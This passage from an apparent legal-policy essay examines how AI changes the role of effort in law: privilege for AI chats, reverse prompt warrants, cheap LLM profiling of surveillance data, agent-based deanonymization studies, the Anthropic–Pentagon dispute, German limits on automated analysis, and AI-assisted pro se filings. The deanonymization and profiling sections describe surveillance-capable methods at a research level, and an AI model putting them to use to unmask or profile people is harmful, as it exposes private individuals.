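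In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read documents recording Heppner's conversations with Claude. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Judge Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer and that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed training and disclosure. He also found that Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, though he thought this a closer question. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not apply either, because the lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy.

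Rakoff left open what would happen if a lawyer told a client to use Claude, in which case Claude might count as the lawyer's helper. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists other open questions, including whether a private version of the tool or a different privacy policy would change the result. Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case-Strategy Communications with Gen-AI Tool Not Privileged* (2026) adds that the opinion did not address users who opt out of training.

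The opinion is weakest in its finding on confidentiality. Rakoff did not consider Claude enough of a person to be a lawyer, yet he treated telling it something as telling a third party. Kemp's *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result for the Wrong Reasons* criticizes the judge for relying on the broadest rights Anthropic reserved without checking which terms and settings governed Heppner's account. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree with the outcome but ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would now lose the privilege.

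Other judges have disagreed about work product, though partly because they applied different rules.

| Case (2026) | Who used the AI tool | Protected as work product? |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* (federal, New York) | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | No |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal, Michigan) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Yes |
| *Tate Group* (Texas) | A company's principal, not a lawyer | Yes, but the company had to disclose material shared with ChatGPT |
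| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York state) | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes; the judge quashed subpoenas to the AI provider |
| *Shealy v. Seaside* (Massachusetts) | A litigant's romantic partner | No |

In *Warner*, as Mondaq reports, the judge reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so using one does not reveal anything to an opponent. The judge in *Shealy*, quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), followed *Heppner* and would protect work done with AI only if a lawyer had directed it. Together, these rulings can leave people who represent themselves better protected than people who have lawyers but consult a chatbot on their own. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) notes that even protected material may have to be disclosed if the other side shows a substantial need for it.

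*Heppner* was a ruling about privilege, and it does not establish that police can get anyone's chats. The agents searched the house under a warrant that Heppner did not challenge, and they took the documents from him, not from Anthropic. Rakoff also wrote four months before *Chatrie*, in which Kagan put little weight on users' agreement to a company's terms. Courts interpret privilege narrowly because it keeps evidence from everyone, even police with a warrant, so a conversation that is not privileged can still be private from the police.

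### Searching for whoever typed the words

Investigators usually have a suspect before they seek a warrant for chats with an AI assistant. The FBI, for example, obtained a warrant for a known suspect's prompts to Grok. In a reverse search, investigators use a warrant to find out who typed particular words. Police have sent Google many such warrants for search terms, and providers of AI assistants can expect them too.

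The first known federal warrant to OpenAI falls between the two. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted some prompts and replies into the chat. According to heise's *Precedent*, one prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a character from Star Trek, and one reply was a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account and hand over its other conversations, along with names, addresses and payment data, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

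The agent didn't know the person's name but had good reason to suspect whoever had received those replies. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, therefore thinks the warrant was properly limited. A warrant for everyone who asked about a street address would instead cover an arsonist along with party guests and a pizza delivery driver. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so if one in 100,000 of them asked a particular question in a week, a search for that question would return 8,000 people.

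Laperruque and Ringrose describe a justification for geofence warrants that Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the argument in *Chatrie*. Everyone near a robbery may be a witness, so there can be probable cause to think that each person's data will help. That does not work for prompts, since asking the same question about a poison does not make someone a witness. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court recognized that a user has an interest in his Google search history but admitted evidence from a reverse keyword warrant because the police had acted in good faith.

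OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which would rule out most reverse searches if the company kept to it. Google also resisted some reverse searches, yet geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. The law professor Paul Ohm proposes that Congress ban reverse searches by default and at first allow only geofence warrants, with a limit on how many people the police may identify. A reverse prompt search would then be illegal until Congress approved that category.

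A search for exact words misses most of what people type, because few phrase a question the same way. A warrant could instead require a provider to have a model read every conversation and pick out users who seemed to be planning a burglary, or seeking an abortion in a state that bans it. No such warrant is publicly known. If police asked for one, they could borrow the users' own argument that a program's reading reveals nothing to anyone, and say that they had searched only the people the program picked. Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie* offers a response, because in his view the government had already conducted a search when it made Google go through the data at the first step, before any officer saw a name.

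## Machine analysis of data the state already holds or buys

Police who have a suspect's bank statements or a month of license plate sightings can usually go through them as often as they like. Search law mostly regulates how the government acquires information, and puts far fewer limits on how officials analyze it afterward. In *Johnson v. Quander* (2006), a man on probation objected that the government would keep his DNA profile and compare it with crime scene evidence for years. The federal appeals court in Washington held that taking his blood was a lawful search, and that later checking the stored profile against a database was not a search.

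There are exceptions. Under *Riley v. California* (2014), officers who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest still need a warrant to look at what is on it. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit decided that the search took place when police looked at images they already had. The most direct challenge concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. The database also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and FBI agents can search it for those Americans. In January 2025 a federal judge held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that such searches violate the Fourth Amendment when done without a warrant, according to Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access*.

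These rulings protect the contents of phones and messages, or a nearly complete record of people's movements. They do not protect a bank statement from being read again if the police could get it without a search in the first place. Courts seldom had to worry about this because a person had to do the reading, and few people were ever available. Bankston and Soltani left the expense of that reading out of their estimates.

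### What it costs to read a city's records

Suppose an agency has a year of one resident's messages, purchases and car sightings, and wants a short report on the person's habits, friends and beliefs. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- The resident sends and receives 50 messages a day of 20 words each, makes two purchases, and passes three plate readers. Each purchase or sighting takes up ten words. That comes to 1,050 words a day, or 383,250 a year.
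- The human reader is an FBI agent at Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, who reads 250 words a minute and takes no time to write the report.
- The machine is Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives its price as $0.626 per million tokens of input and $5 per million tokens of output. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes, and three words make about four tokens.
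- The model writes 10,000 tokens per resident, including its working notes.

| | Agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| One resident | 25.6 hours, $1,278 | 37 cents |
| A city of a million | $1.28 billion | $370,000 |

A human agent costs about 3,450 times as much as the model for the same work. Reading the whole city's data would take about 9,800 agents working fifty-hour weeks for a year, while the model would cost less than three of those agents. Having the model read everything ten times to check its work would raise its cost to $3.70 a resident, and the agents would still cost 345 times as much.

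Messages make up 95 percent of the words, and the police can't lawfully collect everyone's messages. Records of purchases and sightings are easier to get. Without the messages, an agent would need 73 minutes to read the data on each resident, which would cost $61 million for the whole city. Using the model would cost about $65,000, roughly half of what one agent costs in a year.

The estimate leaves out the cost of checking the model's conclusions. Suppose the agency asks the model which residents are planning a serious crime. If 100 of them are, and the model finds 90 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag 10,089 people, fewer than one in a hundred of whom would be planning such a crime. Having agents read all of those people's files in full would cost $12.9 million, about 35 times the cost of running the model. That expense would tempt the agency to check less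 carefully.

### Finding out who wrote anonymous posts

The example assumes that every record has a name attached. Much of what people write online doesn't, and working out who wrote it used to take an investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do it instead. The test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After a model summarized each user's posts and the researchers had names, links and usernames removed, an agent with web search tried to name the person.

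It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and made no guess for most of the rest. It identified 67 percent of all the targets (its recall), and 90 percent of its guesses were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A second experiment used a fixed pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts instead of the open web. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to these accounts. A model condensed each account into a short biography, and software converted the biographies into lists of numbers so that a computer could quickly find the hundred most similar to a given profile. One model picked the most likely match from the hundred, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of guesses were right, this method found 45 percent of the accounts. An adaptation of the best-known older technique,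 which had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1 percent.

Bigger pools make the task only a little harder. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues project about 45 percent with a million. The amount people write matters more. The researchers split Reddit users' film comments into two sets and tried to match them. They succeeded for 3 percent of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

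People who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, so recall is probably lower for people who are. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases. If so, an agency that ran the agent on a million accounts would spend at most $4 million and attach the wrong person's name to about 74,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues also point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the cost.

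Most later work has similar findings. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) reports that agents working on mobility records identified 72 percent of the people who could be identified unambiguously, and that each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) compares AI agents with the older technique on the Netflix data. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. With two, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79 percent of the time and the older technique at most 60 percent, though Claude 4.5 did worse than either.

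Careful anonymization can still work. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes an attempt to identify 98,501 people in search data anonymized for the purposes of a European competition law. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports that the testers identified 0.094 percent of them. The more automated methods identified more people, but only 5.2 percent of their proposed matches were correct, compared with 11.3 percent when a person made a final check.

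### Buying data instead of demanding it

Phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers buy and resell them. By April 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel had confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' location data, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026). The senator said that immigration and border agencies and the Pentagon can also buy it. Reader Supported News reports a $22.8 million government contract for CLEAR, a database run by Thomson Reuters, and a February 2026 deal that gave the Border Patrol access to Clearview's face search. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* points out that surveillance under Section 702 has statutory limits and court oversight, whereas an agency that buys data needs only a procurement contract.

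The government's defenders make three arguments that buying data is not a search. The broker sells willingly, so nobody is forced to hand anything over. Any company could buy the same data, so the government learns only what an ordinary customer could. And the phone's owner agreed to the app's terms, so the third-party doctrine applies.

*Chatrie* badly weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by accepting an app's terms, since Chatrie had opted in too. The argument that any company could buy the data has the same weakness as Rehnquist's reasoning in *Knotts*, because hardly anyone expects a stranger to buy a record of their movements. But advertisers buy such records all the time, and a court could decide that people should know this.

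The strongest remaining argument for letting agencies buy location data without a warrant is that the broker consents to the sale. The Chatrie ruling did not concern a purchase, since Google handed over the data because a warrant required it to. But if obtaining two hours of someone's location history is a search because of what it reveals, it should still be a search when an agency pays for the data. Agencies may answer that brokers' data identifies devices by number and omits the owners' names. That answer is less convincing now that an AI agent can often find the name for a few dollars.

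The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would settle the matter by barring federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. The House passed a version in 2024, but it did not become law. In 2026 its supporters tried again with the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress that includes the ban as its second title and would extend Section 702 for four years. In May the House Appropriations Committee added similar language to a funding bill, according to *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026), a press release from Demand Progress, which campaigns for the ban.

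Supporters saw the renewal of Section 702 as their best chance to pass the ban. On June 11 the House failed to pass even a short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). No version of the ban had become law by then.

### Anthropic and the defense department

In early 2026 the question of what the government may do with data it lawfully holds became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic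 to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In a February statement quoted in Just Security's *Questions Congress Should Ask Before Renewing Section 702*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the example of the government buying records of people's movements, web browsing and associations. He thought such surveillance was legal "only because the law has not yet caught up".

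The department held that elected officials and their appointees make military decisions, and that no supplier should be able to veto those decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called "illegal".

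Parnell and Amodei can both be right, because "mass surveillance" covers different things. Tapping everyone's phones without a court order is illegal, but running a language model over location and browsing records that the department has bought mostly isn't, at least under any settled rule. A promise to stay within the law therefore doesn't rule out the use that most worried Anthropic. A brief that the ACLU and CDT (2026) filed in support of Anthropic describes how much data the department and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

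Anthropic refused to give way by the department's February 27 deadline. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told defense contractors to stop doing business with it. On August 27 the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a different statute, finding that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither case was about whether the surveillance itself would be legal.

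A company's terms are a poor substitute for a legal limit. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or shut off a model once the department has it, so the ban on mass surveillance was only a contractual promise. The department could also use another company's model. Its objection to a supplier's veto is partly reasonable, since Anthropic is unelected. These are reasons for Congress to set the limit in law.

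### The German judgments

German constitutional law has a rule that applies to analysis itself. In 1983 the West German government planned a census and meant to let local authorities use the answers to correct their population registers. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census, and that December it struck down parts of the law, including the comparison with the registers, but allowed most of the census questions. It reasoned that no data is trivial under automatic processing, because a computer can combine a harmless fact with others to reveal something that matters. Protection therefore has to depend on how officials may use and combine the data as well as on how intimate each item is. From the constitution's guarantees of dignity and personality, the court derived a right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide, in principle, who may learn and use their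 personal data.

Forty years later the court applied this right to police software. Hesse and Hamburg had passed laws allowing police to link separate databases and analyze them automatically to prevent serious crimes. Hamburg had not used its power, but police in Hesse were using theirs thousands of times a year. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the German Federal Constitutional Court found the powers too broad. It reasoned that reusing stored data interferes with the rights of everyone whose data is included, and that automated analysis interferes further because it can produce new knowledge and come close to a full profile of a person.

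The court did not ban the software, but it held that how strong a justification the police need depends on how much data they include, what methods they use, how often the results are wrong or discriminatory, and whether anyone can retrace how the program reached its results. For the most intrusive methods, the police need an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set no such threshold, allowed self-learning systems, and did not distinguish suspects from people who were in the files for other reasons.

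The judges struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under certain conditions. Police had to suspect that a particularly serious offense had happened and expect similar ones that would endanger people or the state. They had to explain each use in writing, and they could not include data from sources such as bugged homes or undercover agents in the analysis.

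The judgment bears on the argument from cost because it treats some labor-saving software more leniently. If a statute limits the data and methods so tightly that the police learn no more than they could realistically have found out by hand, "albeit more slowly and laboriously", it may be enough for them to use the data only for the purpose for which they collected it. The judges therefore did not object to speed itself. On a literal reading, this exception could excuse the sort of change that worried Alito in *Jones*, since agents can follow one car or read one file by hand. But the exception covers only what the police could "realistically" have found out that way. No police force could realistically assign 9,800 people to read a city's records, so software that did that work should not qualify.

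Unlike the American judges who upheld the use of plate readers, the court also judged the laws by everything they permitted, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist.

### For and against limits on use

A limit on use restricts what officials may do with information after they have it. American law already contains some such limits. The Census Bureau may not give individual answers to the police, and federal prosecutors generally need a court order to get someone's tax return for a case unrelated to tax.

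Supporters of broader limits can point out that rules on acquisition come too late for data the government has already collected or bought. The government may have acquired each record lawfully and for a good reason, at a time when nobody could have read them all. A limit on analysis would apply where the harm arises. It also need not stop ordinary police work, since an officer could still look up one car. A program that profiled every driver would need a warrant or a statute that allowed it.

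The best argument on the other side is that police should use what they lawfully know. A detective who rereads an old file and notices a connection has done nothing wrong, and software that finds it faster may solve a murder or clear an innocent suspect. The line between lookup and analysis is also hard to draw, since even a simple search box sorts and filters. And limits on use are hard to enforce. When police demand records from a company, the company knows and can object, as Google did with the officers in Chatrie's case, but nobody outside the government sees an agency query its own database. Section 702 has rules on use and a court to supervise it, yet the senator who spoke in April cited major compliance problems that the surveillance court had found the month before.

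Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, takes a middle position on how large a search is when a program goes through a huge database and returns a few results. He argues that the size depends on what information the program exposes to human observation, which is determined mainly by its filter settings, and not on how much data it scans. On this view, if a model reads a million residents' files and gives an officer ten names, the search covers whatever those ten results reveal, along with anything the officer can infer about everyone else.

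This approach avoids treating every automated scan as a limitless search, which would be unconstitutional whatever the reason for it. It could also handle a program that reads a year of someone's records and reports only that the person probably has cancer. That short report would expose a lot, because Kerr counts what it implies as well as what it states. The approach has more trouble with software that acts on its own conclusions. If a program adds travelers to a list for extra screening and no official ever sees why, the analysis harms them without exposing anything to anyone.

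Kerr had hoped *Chatrie* might settle the question (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Final Version, "Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment"*, 2026), but the justices left it open. Even if courts adopt Kerr's view, it may do little about data an agency has bought, unless they also decide that a purchase can be a search.

Legislators could address the enforcement problem by requiring agencies to log each analysis, with its purpose and the number of people it covered, and to have an outside body review the logs. Until recently, reviewers could have read only a small sample, but a model can now read all of them. An officer who ran fifty queries a day and gave a twenty-word reason for each would write about as many words in a year as the resident's messages contain, and the model could read the year's reasons for about 35 cents.

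## Courts and agencies that relied on effort to limit demand

In 1789 Congress gave people the right to represent themselves in federal court, but the right is hard to use. Someone who sues without a lawyer has to work out whether a federal court can hear the case, set out facts that amount to a legal claim, and answer the other side's motions. Most people with a grievance never tried. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 percent of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

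People can also request government records, complain to regulators and comment on rules that federal agencies propose. A judge has to rule on each suit, and an agency has to search its files for requested records and answer significant comments before it adopts a rule. Lawmakers set few limits on how often people could use these rights, because writing took time. The argument about effort applies here with the roles reversed, since AI now makes writing easy for the public and the government has to do the work that follows.

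### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best evidence comes from federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases involving someone without a lawyer stayed near 11 percent for about two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened, and was nearly absent from patent and securities cases.

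It is hard to prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time. Shah and Levy claim only that the rise is difficult to explain without AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) uses prisoners as a comparison group, since they are much less able to use chatbots. By fiscal 2025 the self-represented share of other cases had risen 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where a plaintiff fills in a one-page form. This is some evidence that AI caused the rise elsewhere, because AI can save people little effort where there is little to draft.

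Researchers have also checked court filings for AI-written text. Shah and Levy ran a text detector on 1,600 federal complaints, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, 1 percent of those from 2023, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, a Stanford study found signs of AI in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. The Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder as models learn to imitate human writing. Neither study can show how many of these suits people would have filed without AI.

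Fabricated citations are a separate problem, and lawyers are responsible for many of them. In April 2026 Surden said there were at least 1,000 recorded incidents of lawyers citing made-up authorities in federal courts (Saxena, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, 2026). People without lawyers have more trouble catching the mistakes because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

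### Complaints, records requests and comments

Outside the courts, the evidence is thinner. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text in consumers' complaints to the federal financial regulator by late 2024, but their estimate doesn't show whether more people complained.

Federal agencies received about 1.2 million requests under the Freedom of Information Act in fiscal 2023 and 1.5 million in fiscal 2024, according to the Justice Department. More than half went to the Department of Homeland Security, mostly from people seeking their immigration files. Agencies do not record whether AI drafted a request, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

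Fake comments flooded a federal rulemaking before modern chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used simple software to send more than 7 million under invented names. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal from Idaho, more than half of all those submitted. People who tried to tell them from genuine comments did no better than chance. Repeated wording had exposed many of the 2017 comments as fake, and Weiss showed that AI could avoid it.

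| Measure | Figures | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer | About 11% until fiscal 2022, 16.8% in fiscal 2025 | Probably large, but nobody has isolated it |
| Federal complaints with AI-written text | 1% in 2023, 18% in early 2026 | Estimated with a detector, for lawyers and others together |
| Self-represented cases assigned to judges in Australia's Federal Court | 477, then 861 a year later | The court's figures do not address it |
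| Federal records requests | 1.2 million in fiscal 2023, 1.5 million in fiscal 2024 | Unknown |
| Civil filings in Colorado's federal court | 7,000 in 2026, double the usual number | A forecast that also reflects immigration cases |

The Australian figures come from EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). A magistrate judge made the Colorado forecast, which Focal News reported in *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026).

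### Flood or access

Some judges already describe the new filings as a flood. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Shah and Levy's data support the concern. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first six months than before AI. Part of the increase comes from a larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers on both sides got busier too. Congress sets the number of federal judges and has added few since 1990, and current guidance does not allow judges to use AI to draft opinions. So far cases take no longer to resolve, so judges and their staff are somehow handling the extra filings.

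The other view is that the effort of drafting a complaint had been keeping out people with real claims. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored complaints for features typical of AI writing, flagged those above a threshold, and compared them with the rest. People with no earlier suit in the sample filed 79 percent of the flagged complaints and 70 percent of the others, which is evidence against the idea that a few obsessive litigants are responsible. The flagged complaints cited more law, yet judges dismissed 61 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of the others, and the people who filed them won no more often. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has given people access to drafting without giving them better access to remedies.

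Shah and Levy, however, found that outcomes for self-represented people had barely changed. The two results are compatible. If AI wrote about 14 percent of complaints, as Cohen-Sasson estimates for the fields and format studied, and those were dismissed 7.5 percentage points more often than the rest, the overall dismissal rate would rise by only about one point.

More people can also win even if no one's chances improve. Among self-represented cases that ended within six months, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Judges therefore dismissed roughly two and a half more cases for each additional settlement. Some of those settlements will have been small payments to end weak cases, but some of the plaintiffs presumably had good claims and would otherwise have got nothing.

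A single filing can both help a court and add to its work. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better pleadings from people without lawyers and more informed replies to motions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Scanlon also recalled a brief that "seemed to make a lot of sense" until it turned out to cite cases that did not exist. Without AI, the person who filed that brief might have sent something incoherent, or missed the deadline and lost. Instead, the judge got a readable argument but had to check every citation. Treating AI-assisted filings and good filings as separate groups would therefore not help courts much.

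### Rules that were rarely enforced

Governments also relied on effort to limit their own demands on people. Many minor rules on traffic, taxes and licenses were tolerable partly because officials seldom enforced them. For decades, Americans who bought goods from out-of-state sellers usually owed their own state a tax on the purchase, but hardly anyone paid it. Pursuing each buyer for a few dollars would have cost more than it raised. The Supreme Court made collection practical in 2018 by letting states demand the money from sellers instead.

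Software could enforce such rules against everyone, but somebody first has to turn them into code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this step in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that would issue speeding tickets. They told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent, and gave a third a specification that had passed legal review.

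Some programs issued no tickets for the trip, while others issued one for every reading above the limit. The specification reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. The programmers agreed on how fast the car had gone, but they had to settle questions the speed limit leaves open, such as whether ten readings in a row above the limit are one offense or ten, and whether going one mile an hour over for one second counts at all. A police officer with a radar gun rarely faces the first question, and settles the second by not bothering to pull the driver over.

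*When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines rules that software enforces using tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' working hours. It finds the rules so unclear in places that programmers in effect decide what is legal.

Even with perfect code, the penalties would be too high. Suppose a commuter speeds twice every working day, or 500 times a year, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught each time and a $200 fine. The commuter gets a ticket about every two years. A system that caught every violation would issue 500 tickets a year, for $100,000. No legislature would choose that penalty for ordinary commuting, just as Congress did not mean to set damages of $7 trillion for scraping search results.

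AI agents would extend automated enforcement beyond what a sensor can measure, such as a car's speed. A language model can compare a tax return with the filer's online sales, or find people advertising haircuts without a license. Reading a year of one resident's records would cost 37 cents, so a city could look for many minor violations at once.

There is a good case for thorough enforcement of some rules. Speed cameras reduce crashes, and honest taxpayers make up for what others don't pay. Automatically ticketing every violator would also remove officers' choice of whom to stop, which people have reason to distrust. The deputy in Melisa Kyle's case relied on an unsignaled lane change, which most drivers have made. But if software detects every violation and officials still choose which ones to pursue, their discretion grows, because they will have grounds to act against everyone. Thorough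 enforcement is fairer only if officials must act on all violations or none, and voters are unlikely to tolerate action on all of them.

### What could replace the effort

Courts and agencies can put other obstacles where the effort used to be. Each one keeps out different people.

| Replacement | What it limits | Whom it tends to shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | New cases or requests | People with small claims who don't qualify for a waiver |
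| Identity checks | Invented people | People without documents, or with reasons to stay anonymous |
| Page limits | Reading time per filing | People with complicated cases who can't write briefly |
| Duty to check AI output | Fabricated citations | People without legal databases |
| AI triage | Staff time | People whose claims are unusual or badly explained |
| Rewriting the rule | The need for drafting, or the right itself | Few people if it simplifies, a whole group if it narrows the right |

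Courts could use fees instead of effort to limit demand, but federal courts already charge $405 to file a civil case, and most of the growth in self-represented cases came from people the fee did not deter. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42 to 36 percent as their numbers grew. Combined with the filing counts, this implies that cases with a waiver rose by about 31 percent and cases without one by about 72 percent. A much higher fee would deter some of the plaintiffs without a waiver, starting with those who have the least money, whether or not their claims are good. It also wouldn't affect the documents people file after a case begins, which are a large part of the new burden.

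Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake net neutrality comments. They do less for courts, which already know who is suing. That knowledge does let a court restrict people who abuse the system. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from representing himself in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). But such bans would do little to reduce filings if most new plaintiffs are suing for the first time.

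Several courts are asking filers to check AI output themselves. Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and self-represented people to verify citations and evidence that AI produces, with sanctions that can end a case (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). New York has a similar model rule, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) objects that it puts the burden on those least able to use the justice system. Requiring verification is still reasonable for cases invented by AI, since judges and opponents would otherwise have to do the checking, but courts that require it should give people free access to the cases they have to check.

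AI could also help courts review files. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the defendant. In 4 percent, defects should have prevented any judgment, and another 32 percent contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. In a test with 66 law students, an AI assistant cut errors by up to 62 percent and time by up to 34 percent on the requirements that took the most searching. These results are good evidence for software that helps a person check a file, but they provide little evidence about software that decides which files a person sees, where a mistake would harm someone with no lawyer to notice it.

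Rewriting the rule takes longest and probably works best. California's small claims form requires so little writing that AI makes hardly any difference. Some federal claims could start with a similar form, although simpler forms would lead more people to file, and someone would have to hear their cases. Outdated requirements are also getting easier to find. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a tool Stanford researchers built that searched 500 million words of state law for them.

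Laws on minor offenses also need rewriting if machines are going to enforce them. A legislature could restore some of the effort of enforcement by requiring an officer to review and sign every ticket, as several states do for traffic cameras. Otherwise it would have to decide what officers now decide at the roadside, including how far over the speed limit a driver must go, and for how long, to get a ticket. It would also have to decide how large the fine should be when every speeder is caught.
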